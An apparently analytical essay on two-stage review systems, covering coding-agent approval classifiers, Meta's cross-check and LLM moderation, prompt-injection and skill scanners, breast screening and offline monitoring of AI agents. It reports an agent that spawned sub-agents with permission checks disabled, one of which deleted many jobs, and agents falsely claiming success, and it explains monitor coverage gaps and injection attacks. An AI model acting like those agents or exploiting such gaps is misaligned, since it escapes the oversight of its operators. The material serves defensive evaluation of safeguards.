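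The position of the boundary therefore matters as much as the reviewer's skill. OpenAI advises people who get too many reviews to adjust the boundary before making the reviewer more lenient. They can, for instance, let one specific test command run without approval. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" is too broad, which is why Claude Code drops such rules in auto mode. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written that rule. They also found a settings file that always allowed a command for starting another Codex agent with its safeguards switched off.

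OpenAI's reviewer also receives more input than Anthropic's. It sees the agent's visible comments and relevant tool output as well as the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The extra material gives it more context for deciding whether an action is harmless, but also exposes it to the agent's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic found that this material made its checker worse, though that may not be true of a different model with different instructions.

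If the reviewer refuses an action, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, which adds a second clear-only review, this time by a person. The retry still goes through Auto-review, and the reviewing agent can refuse again if its policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. Repeated refusals stop the agent, as they do in Claude Code. Here the limit is three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

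### Cross-check at Meta

Both coding tools hold an action until the reviewer decides. Meta's cross-check programme leaves a suspect post online while it awaits review, so delay is far more harmful.

Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* dates cross-check to 2013. By October 2021, about 660,000 users, pages and other entities were on lists that entitled them to extra review before Meta acted against them. They included politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. The Wall Street Journal revealed details of the programme that autumn from documents a former employee had leaked, and Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice.

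The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, describes the process. When software or a moderator decided that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta normally removed it. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up and went to a regional team. If that team also found a violation, the post went to a more specialised team, which could make exceptions, such as for newsworthy material. Difficult cases could then go to a wider group that included lawyers and public relations staff, and finally to senior executives.

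A post could go through up to five reviews, including the first. One verdict of "not violating" ended the process and kept the post online, whereas removal required every reviewer to agree. This is the chain of clear-only reviews described by the formula 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. If each extra reviewer independently cleared 10% of harmful posts by mistake (b = 0.1), two extra reviews would release 19% of the harmful posts that the first review had caught, and four would release 34%.

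Those formulas leave out the harm done while a case awaits review. Reviews of listed users' posts took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. The longest took 222 days. Since a post gets most of its views soon after it goes up, a harmful one could reach nearly its whole audience before the review ends, even if every reviewer votes to remove it.

In the best-known example, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and the video stayed up for more than a day. According to press reports cited by the Oversight Board, an internal review counted 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog of reviews. The company eventually removed the material, so a count of final decisions would record this as a correct block.

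In 2021 Meta added a second route, open to posts by any user. An algorithm ranked posts that the company was about to act against, partly by how likely the decision was to be mistaken and how many people the post might reach. High-ranking posts stayed up and waited in a queue for human review. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta went ahead with the original decision.

A shortage of reviewers therefore meant that harmful posts by listed users stayed up longer, while harmless posts by ordinary users came down without the extra review that might have kept them up. Meta gave priority to the listed users. The Oversight Board found that 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists came from the United States or Canada, although those countries had only 9% of Facebook's monthly users.

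Reviewers reversed the initial decision in about 80% of the cases they examined through the open route in early 2022, and in about 70% that spring. For listed users, the overturn rate ranged from 30% to 90% over the year. Meta told the Board that the overturn rate was cross-check's "efficacy rate" and that it wanted the rate to be high.

As with Codex, though, a high overturn rate doesn't show that the reversals were right. The Oversight Board saw no evidence that Meta tracked whether final decisions under cross-check were more accurate than its ordinary ones. The algorithm had also picked out doubtful cases, so the 80% doesn't apply to Meta's removals in general. Some later reviewers could apply exceptions that ordinary moderators could not, so a reversal didn't always mean that the first reviewer had misapplied the rules.

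Meta chose this direction deliberately. It told the Board that, for cross-checked content, it generally considered preventing wrong removals more important than limiting views of harmful posts, because of "the perception of censorship". The Board accepted the need to prevent mistakes but objected to protecting people largely according to their commercial value. It recommended that Meta hide or remove the most harmful posts while they await further review, and hire enough reviewers to keep up. Meta agreed to separate business partners from people listed on human rights grounds where possible, but refused to let users apply for a place on the lists.

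### A language model's second opinion

In January 2025 Meta said it had started using large language models to give a second opinion on some content before it took action. This is much cheaper than sending a post through several teams of people, and it adds little delay. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also uses these models to remove posts from human reviewers' queues when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rules. This use is also clear-only, since the model can only clear posts and leaves the rest in the queue for a person.

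Meta has not published error rates for the second opinion by itself. It has published figures for mistaken removals and for prevalence, which is the estimated share of all content views that go to posts that break its rules. The table sets its statements about mistakes beside the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, the category that changed most:

| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views |
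|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1 to 2 of every 10 removals may be wrong | 0.06–0.07% |
| January–March 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| April–June 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | higher, no figure in Meta's summary |
| July–September 2025 | Under 10% of removals wrong on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| October–December 2025 | Similar, apart from a brief surge caused by a bug | 0.15–0.16% |
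| April–June 2026 | About 9% of removals wrong on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Both columns have problems, although they appear at first to show the trade-off expected from clear-only review, with fewer wrong blocks and more missed harm.

The American figures for the first half of 2025 are the hardest to interpret. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the 50% reduction in mistakes. If Meta counted mistakes, it could have halved them by removing half as many posts with the same accuracy. Meta was removing much less. Its spam removals, for instance, fell from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025. Social Media Today similarly argued that the fall in mistakes was misleading because less enforcement also means more harm. The spam figures don't settle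 whether less enforcement explains the reduction, since Meta's estimate for late 2024 excluded large spam attacks and its later claims covered only the United States.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a worldwide measure of precision, the share of removals that are correct. Meta put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It also estimated that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 posts across the two platforms. Because Meta removes less than 1% of posts, its false positive rate (FPR) can be below about 0.1% even though around a tenth of its removals are mistakes.

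Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff estimate this share by re-examining samples of content the company has already acted against. Sometimes two people label a sample and a third settles any disagreement. Since the samples contain nothing Meta left up, precision doesn't measure how much harmful content the second opinion has mistakenly cleared. A company could raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations.

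Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Instagram's improvement is reasonably convincing because Meta used the same measure both times. Facebook's precision has barely changed since autumn 2025. The 2024 estimate of one to two mistakes in every ten removals implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so Facebook's gain since then could be about one to 11 percentage points. The reduction of more than 75% in mistakes in the United States is larger, but it covers only one country and may refer to the number of mistakes rather than their share of removals.

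Even a solid improvement would not show that the second opinion caused it, because Meta changed several other things at about the same time. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and required more confidence before others could remove a post. It also began to rely more on users' reports for less serious violations, added further layers of review in some cases, and loosened some of its rules. Most of these changes could reduce wrong removals without a second opinion.

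Prevalence has similar problems. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from six or seven views in every 10,000 to 20 or 21, but Meta gave a different explanation almost every time the figure moved. For early 2025, it blamed both an increase in sharing and its own efforts to reduce mistakes. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed a further rise to those efforts alone and said it had taken steps to limit the increase. By the third quarter, it mainly cited changes in how reviewers were trained and labelled the samples. The fall at the end of 2025 followed adjustments to its detection software, and Meta attributed the rise in 2026 to real-world events.

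Meta's explanations for the first two quarters are the best evidence here for a trade-off. Meta had a strong incentive to present its new policy as harmless, yet it acknowledged that reducing wrong removals had let more violent content through. However, it attributed this to the whole set of changes and did not say how much each one contributed. Most other categories stayed roughly level during this period, which suggests that the harm was limited, at least among the kinds Meta measures.

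Later comparisons are less reliable because the measurement has changed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which mostly covers the end of 2025, announced that the company would start using AI to help measure prevalence and that the next reports would reflect this. Some of the change in 2026 could therefore come from the new method. Prevalence also depends on how many people see a post. If the second opinion wrongly cleared thousands of posts that hardly anyone viewed, the figure would barely change, even if some of those posts seriously harmed the few people they targeted.

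Meta could run a fairly simple direct test by giving the second opinion to a random half of the posts it was about to remove, then having careful reviewers judge a sample from each half without knowing which half each post came from. The results would show how many harmless posts the model saved from removal and how many harmful ones it let through. Anthropic's table gives comparable figures for auto mode.

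### When the AI makes the first decision

In 2026 Meta began moving language models from the second review to the first decision. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published in March, Meta promises to let AI take the lead only where it has consistently outperformed existing systems in testing. People continue to write the rules and make the most consequential decisions, such as the final ruling on an appeal against the loss of an account.

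Language models took over about half of the requests for human review in 2025, and Meta aims to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times. A model that makes the first decision can take down harmless posts as well as let harmful ones through. A second opinion from a similar model may be less useful, because the two could make the same mistakes.

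Meta reports that in early tests, one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Overall gains were smaller, with language models making 13% fewer mistakes than people and finding 10% more violations, according to a company statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. If those results hold up in everyday use, the models improve on people in both respects, which a clear-only layer cannot do when the first stage is fixed.

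One employee, however, told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly limit their reach, and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. In November 2026 others told the Guardian, whose report Harrison Dupré summarises, that the systems misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that some teams had shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional and points out that users can still appeal.

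Both accounts could be true. Results could be worse in some languages or on difficult subjects despite an average improvement of 13%, and employees are more likely to hear about failures than about the posts a model judged correctly. Precision did not fall in the first half of 2026, but that figure is a worldwide average, and the published data stop in June.

More detailed test results would help. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the four chairs of the Oversight Board, urged Meta to run regular audits and publish test results showing how the models perform across different cultures and conflict zones. Their article, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, published soon after Meta announced its plans, also welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals.

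The employees also said users now find it harder to get mistaken removals reversed. If so, Meta has weakened the human review that can only reverse removals, while about one in eleven removals on Facebook is still a mistake.

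## Second reviewers that can only add a block

A flag-only reviewer usually reads what the first stage allowed. Sometimes it reads only cases that already look suspicious. It can then make the verdict stricter but never milder, for example by changing "ask a person" to "refuse".

### Scanners for agent skills

An agent skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of job, such as writing a report. Outsiders publish skills in public registries, and a malicious one can hide an instruction to send the user's passwords to an attacker. In *RUNTIMETICKETS*, Gao, Liu and He (2026) tested two scanners that inspect a skill before anyone installs it, Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector.

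Both scanners begin with a static stage, which applies fixed rules without a language model. If this stage withholds a skill, the scan ends. Otherwise, a language model reads the skill and can still withhold it. The test set contained 60 malicious skills, each paired with a harmless counterpart. In half of the pairs, the two skills typically differed by a single line.

| Scanner | Stages used | Malicious skills admitted | Harmless skills withheld |
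|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Static only | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Cisco | Static and model | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| SkillSpector | Static only | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| SkillSpector | Static and model | 1.7% | 53.3% |

In Cisco's scanner, the model caught 29 of the 40 malicious skills that the static stage had admitted, but it also withheld one more harmless skill. In SkillSpector, the model caught 27 of 28 and withheld five more harmless skills.

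SkillSpector's static stage blocked 27 of the 32 harmless skills that the full scanner stopped, and the model could not release them. Since the model caught nearly every malicious skill it read, NVIDIA could probably relax the static rules and let the model judge more skills. Nobody has tested this, and the model might miss the malicious skills that the static rules now stop.

The samples are small, so SkillSpector's true miss rate could be as high as 8.9%, and Cisco's could be anywhere from 10.6% to 29.9%. Both scanners also withhold a skill when they can't finish assessing it, so some of the wrong blocks may come from failed scans.

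Half the skills in this test were malicious, but Gao and colleagues cite a survey that confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If the test's error rates held at that base rate, Cisco's model stage would withhold about 22 harmless skills for every malicious one it caught, and SkillSpector's would withhold about 116. Cisco's figure is very rough because it is based on a single extra wrong block.

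### A reviewer that attackers can't turn into an accomplice

Gao and colleagues also built their own flag-only layer. The user's system starts with a grant, which lists the addresses the agent may send to and limits how much it may send. Before each task, a language model reads the task and the skill and proposes a "ticket" with tighter conditions, such as one recipient, one kind of file and one message. The system accepts a ticket only if it stays within the grant. During the task, ordinary code checks every outgoing message against the ticket, without consulting a model.

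The one-way rule is there for security. The model has to read the skill, which an attacker may have written, and hidden instructions in it could lead the model to write a bad ticket. But a ticket can't open a route that the grant had closed, so a bad one can at worst obstruct legitimate work or leave the grant as loose as it was. An attacker who persuades a clear-only reviewer, by contrast, gets a block lifted, which is partly why Anthropic hides tool output from its auto-mode checker.

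Without any check, malicious messages got out in 27.5% of the attack runs in the main experiment. The grant alone reduced that to 15.8%, and the tickets reduced it to zero. The grant let through attacks that sent stolen data to an address the task legitimately used. Tickets could block these attacks too, because they also restricted the content and number of messages. The experiment covered only harm from sending something out, so it doesn't show how tickets would handle file deletion.

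More surprisingly, the grant alone blocked two harmless runs (5.7%), while the grant with tickets blocked none, even though tickets can only add blocks. In both runs, the gate refused a legitimate delivery because of the grant's sending limit. Refused messages don't count towards that limit, so a ticket that stops unnecessary messages may leave room for the legitimate one. Flag-only review can't lower the FPR on a fixed set of cases, but an agent's later actions depend on what happened to its earlier ones. With only two blocked runs, chance could also explain the difference, and the tickets' true rate of wrong blocks could be as high as 9.2%.

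### A filter that can escalate but not release

The Model Context Protocol is a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside tools. Text from those tools can contain prompt injections, so some developers put a filter in front of the model. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, a filter they had built, by checking each of its decisions on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious and 1,521 harmless.

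CASCADE's early stages look for known patterns and compare each text with examples of attacks and ordinary requests. They allow the text, block it or refer it to a person. On their own, they allowed 1,525 texts, blocked 51 and referred 3,424. The referred texts made up 68.5% of all traffic, more than most organisations could check by hand.

In an optional extra stage, a small language model, Llama 3, reviewed 1,628 of the referred texts. CASCADE blocked any text that Llama 3 judged malicious. It could release a text judged harmless only if a further condition held, and the condition never held in this test.

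| Review model's verdict | Malicious texts | Harmless texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,443 | 49 | Blocked |
| Harmless | 33 | 57 | Still referred to a person |
| No firm verdict | 46 of both kinds together | | Still referred to a person |

CASCADE therefore overruled the review model all 90 times that model judged a text harmless. If a referral counts as a block, the filter made 178 wrong blocks and missed 182 harms, with or without the review model. Accepting those 90 judgments would have reduced wrong blocks to 121 but raised missed harms to 215.

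Letting the model release texts would have avoided 57 wrong blocks but missed 33 malicious texts. That trade looks poor in a set where about 70% of the texts were malicious. The model's verdicts would have released 3.7% of all the harmless texts and 0.9% of the malicious ones. If only one text in 100 were malicious, the same rates would release about 390 harmless texts for each malicious one, and nearly nine in ten of the model's blocks would be wrong. On ordinary traffic, CASCADE might therefore be ignoring the model's more reliable verdicts and acting on its less reliable ones.

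The review stage couldn't reduce missed harms either, because all 182 were among the texts that the early stages had allowed, and the model never read those. The review stage could therefore correct neither kind of error, at least when a referral is counted as a block.

It did save people work, cutting the share of traffic waiting for a person from 68.5% to 38.6%, and 97% of the texts that the model removed from the queue were malicious. But the number of harmless texts that CASCADE refused without involving a person rose from 23 (1.5%) to 72 (4.7%). A person might have released the additional 49. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş did not measure how accurately people would have handled the queue, so the audit can't show whether the final decisions became better or worse.

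The stage also slowed the filter from 83.6 requests a second to 1.2, with each review taking about 2.5 seconds. The model was inconsistent too, giving different verdicts within 23 of 360 groups of identical texts in the test set.

These error rates might not hold elsewhere. The developers had tuned CASCADE on the same 5,000 texts, and two thirds of those had been made by placing other texts inside one of five standard wrappers. Each wrapper appeared only on malicious texts or only on harmless ones, so a filter could do well by recognising the wrapper.

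### The safety net in German breast screening

CASCADE's review model can block on its own verdict, whereas the safety net in German breast screening can only prompt a radiologist to reconsider. In the screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's scans, and if either finds them suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall her. The safety net's alert appears only after a radiologist has called highly suspicious scans normal. It marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can accept or reject the alert.

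The PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, followed 463,094 women, including 260,739 whose scans at least one radiologist read with the software. In that group, the safety net worked as follows:

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| Software rated the scans highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called them normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Consensus meeting recalled the woman | 541 |
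| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists saw an alert for fewer than one woman in 100 and changed their minds about half the time. The safety net led to the recall of 337 women without cancer, or about 1.7 for every cancer found, which is low for a flag-only layer. Of the recalls that followed an accepted alert, 38% led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group.

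This happened partly because the developers set the software to flag only about the most suspicious 1.5% of scans. People also dismissed most of the alerts. Radiologists rejected 1,156, and the consensus meeting decided against recalling half of the women whose alerts radiologists had accepted. The software can only add suspicion, but the radiologist or the consensus meeting can remove it before the woman is told anything. Radiologists also took longer over scans with a safety-net alert, typically 99 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for scans the software had not classified.

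Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers, about 12% of all those found in the group, would otherwise have been missed. However, 61 of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, which in some women would never cause illness. Treating those women harms them without any benefit. Some of the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected may also have had cancer, and the researchers planned to look for such cases in two to three years of follow-up.

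Before a radiologist opens the scans, the same software also tags the least suspicious ones as normal (59.4% in this group). The tag is not binding, and radiologists sent 8,032 of the tagged cases to a consensus meeting. Doctors found 20 cancers among them. But the tag may discourage radiologists from raising a doubtful suspicion, which would work against the software's other job.

The study's main result combines the effects of the normal tags and the safety net. After statistical adjustment, screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalls were slightly lower, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The safety net can't have caused that reduction, because it added about two recalls per 1,000, but the normal tags may have offset those. The difference in recalls was also small enough to be due to chance. PRAIM was not a randomised trial,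 and radiologists chose when to use the software. Some preferred it for scans already tagged normal, so the researchers had to adjust the comparison.

An earlier study by the software's maker, Vara, and its collaborators shows what happens as the alarm becomes more sensitive. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the software on old scans and assumed that a radiologist would accept every alert and every normal tag. These are their results for one radiologist at two clinics whose scans the developers had not used in training. The rule for normal tags is the same in every row with software, so only the safety net changes:

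| Safety-net setting | Cancers caught | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without software | 87.2% | 6.6% |
| Strictest | 88.4% | 5.0% |
| Second strictest | 89.8% | 5.7% |
| Second loosest | 90.6% | 6.3% |
| Loosest | 92.1% | 7.9% |

The stricter software settings flag fewer healthy women than a radiologist working without software, because the normal tags cancel some of the radiologist's mistaken suspicions. Each looser software setting catches more cancer and flags more healthy women. At PRAIM's overall rate of 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, the first step away from the strictest setting adds about 80 false alarms for each extra cancer caught, and the last step adds about 170.

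PRAIM's 1.7 unnecessary recalls per cancer isn't directly comparable with the simulation's result, because the simulation counts one radiologist's suspicions before any consensus meeting. The simulation also assumed that nobody would reject an alert, whereas radiologists in PRAIM rejected about half. The old scans used in the simulation included only cancers that screening had already detected, so it could show the software catching cancers that one radiologist had missed, but not cancers that the whole programme had missed. PRAIM could show the latter because doctors followed up the alerts.

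### Monitors that read finished logs

An alert about a mammogram arrives before the woman gets her result, so it can still change what happens to her. But many monitors of AI agents, including OpenAI's, work only after the agent has acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how these monitors read transcripts, the records of what an agent did, and pass suspicious ones to people.

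Reading sessions afterwards doesn't slow the agent, and a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time without stopping anyone's work. A monitor can also compare many sessions. Anthropic has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary of the company's report.

If an action is irreversible once it runs, a later check "can only document the result", as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts it. The monitor also cannot restore a harmless command that an earlier safeguard refused.

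The delay can be long. In August 2026, while collecting transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search for cybersecurity incidents had missed. One incident in that set dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic notified the people affected at least six months after it happened. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again, or one per 2.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed.

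A monitor also misses whatever it doesn't read. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors covered some kinds of internal traffic completely but only 0.2% of one large category, and the cyber incidents that led to a worse risk rating all occurred in that category. If a monitor read 0.2% of transcripts and recognised 90% of the harmful ones it read, it would catch about one harmful transcript in 550.

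In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out from the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

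Anthropic has since moved some of its checks earlier. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for the company's cybersecurity tests that blocks dangerous actions before they run, and a similar one for high-risk training. Anthropic also extended its monitoring of finished transcripts to most other internal use of its advanced agents.

Late review can still be useful when an earlier safeguard fails. From May 2025 to April 2026, a wrong setting switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters for about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could scan them afterwards, though too late to withhold any answer from a contractor. The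 scan flagged 1,197 transcripts. The company set aside all but 62, mostly because the others came from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and found no worrying misuse in those 62.

### How false alarms pile up

A low base rate can make most blocks wrong even when the FPR is low, and the same goes for a monitor's alarms. With an FPR of a, an FNR of b and a base rate of r:

Share of alarms that are real = (1 − b)r / [(1 − b)r + a(1 − r)]

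When r is very small, there are roughly a / [(1 − b)r] false alarms for each real one. If harm becomes ten times rarer, there are ten times as many false alarms for each real one.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives figures for a simple detector of "false success", when an agent reports finishing a task that it has failed. Set to flag 10% of runs, the detector caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its alarms were wrong. Those figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes and that the FPR was about 5.4%. Here is the same detector on 10,000 runs with rarer failures:

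| Base rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% (as tested) | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1% | 72 | about 530 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 7 | about 540 | 1.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.7 | about 540 | 0.1% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the runs in every row are harmless. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the FPR would have to fall from 5.4% to about 0.007% for half the alarms to be real again. The German safety net has an easier task because cancer in screening, though rare, is more common than one in 10,000. About one in 11 of its alerts led to a diagnosis.

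Anthropic's monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, but that comes to about 100,000 a week, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 200 people working full time. People review about 50 a week, or one flagged transcript in 2,000.

An automatic second stage discards most of the remaining alarms. It can only cancel alarms, so it is a clear-only review on top of a flag-only monitor. If it cancels a real alarm, the harm is missed. How often that happens is unknown. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a person after the later filters. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything its employees had flagged themselves, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI wants both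 companies to publish the share of simulated attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection.

Ranking alarms is less drastic than discarding them. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks alarms for human review and leaves the monitor's original decisions in force. No alarm is deleted, so people can return to one later if new evidence turns up. But if a week brings more alarms than 50 people could review and the company reads only 50 transcripts, the alarm ranked 10,000th will go unread, just as if a filter had deleted it.

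## When the second reviewer shares the first one's mistakes

A second reviewer adds little if it errs on the same cases as the first. It may see the first verdict and go along with it, or it may reach the same wrong answer on its own because the case misleads both reviewers. Most of the calculations so far assume that neither happens.

### The effect of repeating a verdict

Suppose the second reviewer repeats the first verdict with probability r and judges the case afresh otherwise. Under clear-only review, a harmless case stays blocked if the first reviewer blocks it and the second either repeats the block or looks afresh and makes the same mistake:

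FPR = a₁[r + (1 − r)a₂]

A harmful case gets through if the first reviewer allows it. It also gets through if the first blocks it and the second looks afresh and wrongly releases it:

FNR = b₁ + (1 − b₁)(1 − r)b₂

Flag-only review exchanges the two patterns:

FPR = a₁ + (1 − a₁)(1 − r)a₂

FNR = b₁[r + (1 − r)b₂]

When r is 0, these are the formulas for independent reviewers. As r approaches 1, every term multiplied by 1 − r disappears, and both designs fall back to the first reviewer's own rates, a₁ and b₁. Here is the earlier example of 10,000 cases with rising values of r:

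| r | Clear-only: wrong blocks | Clear-only: missed harms | Flag-only: wrong blocks | Flag-only: missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 28 | 1,436 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 520 | 19 | 1,213 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 896 | 12 | 1,035 | 9 |
| 1 | 990 | 10 | 990 | 10 |

Repetition shrinks the layer's benefits and its harms by the same factor. At r = 0.5, the clear-only reviewer clears half as many harmless cases, and half as many harmful ones, as it would without repetition. The effect is the same as skipping the second review for half the cases, except that the organisation still pays to review all of them.

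Using a single value of r is a simplification. If the second reviewer mostly goes along with first verdicts that are wrong but plausible, the layer's benefit shrinks more than its harm does.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an unusually direct count of the dangerous commands that both a human reviewer and a classifier missed. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Auto mode's classifier evaluated the same commands.

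| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a person acts as a flag-only second reader behind the classifier, they catch 6 of its 116 misses. They would have caught about 16 if their errors were independent of the classifier's, since people blocked 13.6% of the commands overall. If the classifier reads second instead, it catches 800 of the person's 910 misses, close to the 810 expected under independence. In either order, the two together stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

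The testers had no classifier verdict to copy, so the overlap is probably because some commands look harmless to both people and software.

The study has serious limits. Every command was dangerous, so it can't show how often either reviewer blocks harmless work, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. Auto mode's known misses mostly involve misreading what the user agreed to, and real users, unlike the testers, know what they meant. They might therefore catch more than 6 of 116. Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default.

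Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction, but users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

### Approval by habit

Users of Claude Code now accept 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in 100 were harmful. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval is more telling, because it shows that they do object when a question seems worth reading.

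In the tester study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue within a session is only part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

The damage that habit does depends on which kind of review the person is carrying out. Behind a flag-only layer, someone who approves without reading leaves the first decision standing, which is the r of the formulas above. The review is wasted but does no harm. Manual approval in Claude Code is clear-only, because the program stops the action and the user can lift the stop. Here the habitual approver cancels the first decision. If he or she approves without looking with probability h, and otherwise judges afresh, then:

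FNR = b₁ + (1 − b₁)[h + (1 − h)b₂]

As h approaches 1, so does the FNR, and the system lets through everything that the first stage stopped.

Many users go further and approve actions in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

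### Language models that err on the same cases

Two models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

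A block-or-allow decision has only one wrong answer, so the measure that matters there is how often two models fail on the same case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

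Effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With k = 9 judges and ρ = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. But the Colombian benchmark of legal questions had a similar result. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

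Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two reviewers make the same mistake. Applied to flag-only review, it becomes:

FNR = b₁b₂ + ρ√[b₁(1 − b₁)b₂(1 − b₂)]

The first part is the overlap expected if the reviewers' errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The FPR of clear-only review has the same form, with a in place of b. If the two reviewers miss 10% and 20% of harmful cases, they both miss 2% when their errors are independent and 6.3% when the correlation is 0.36.

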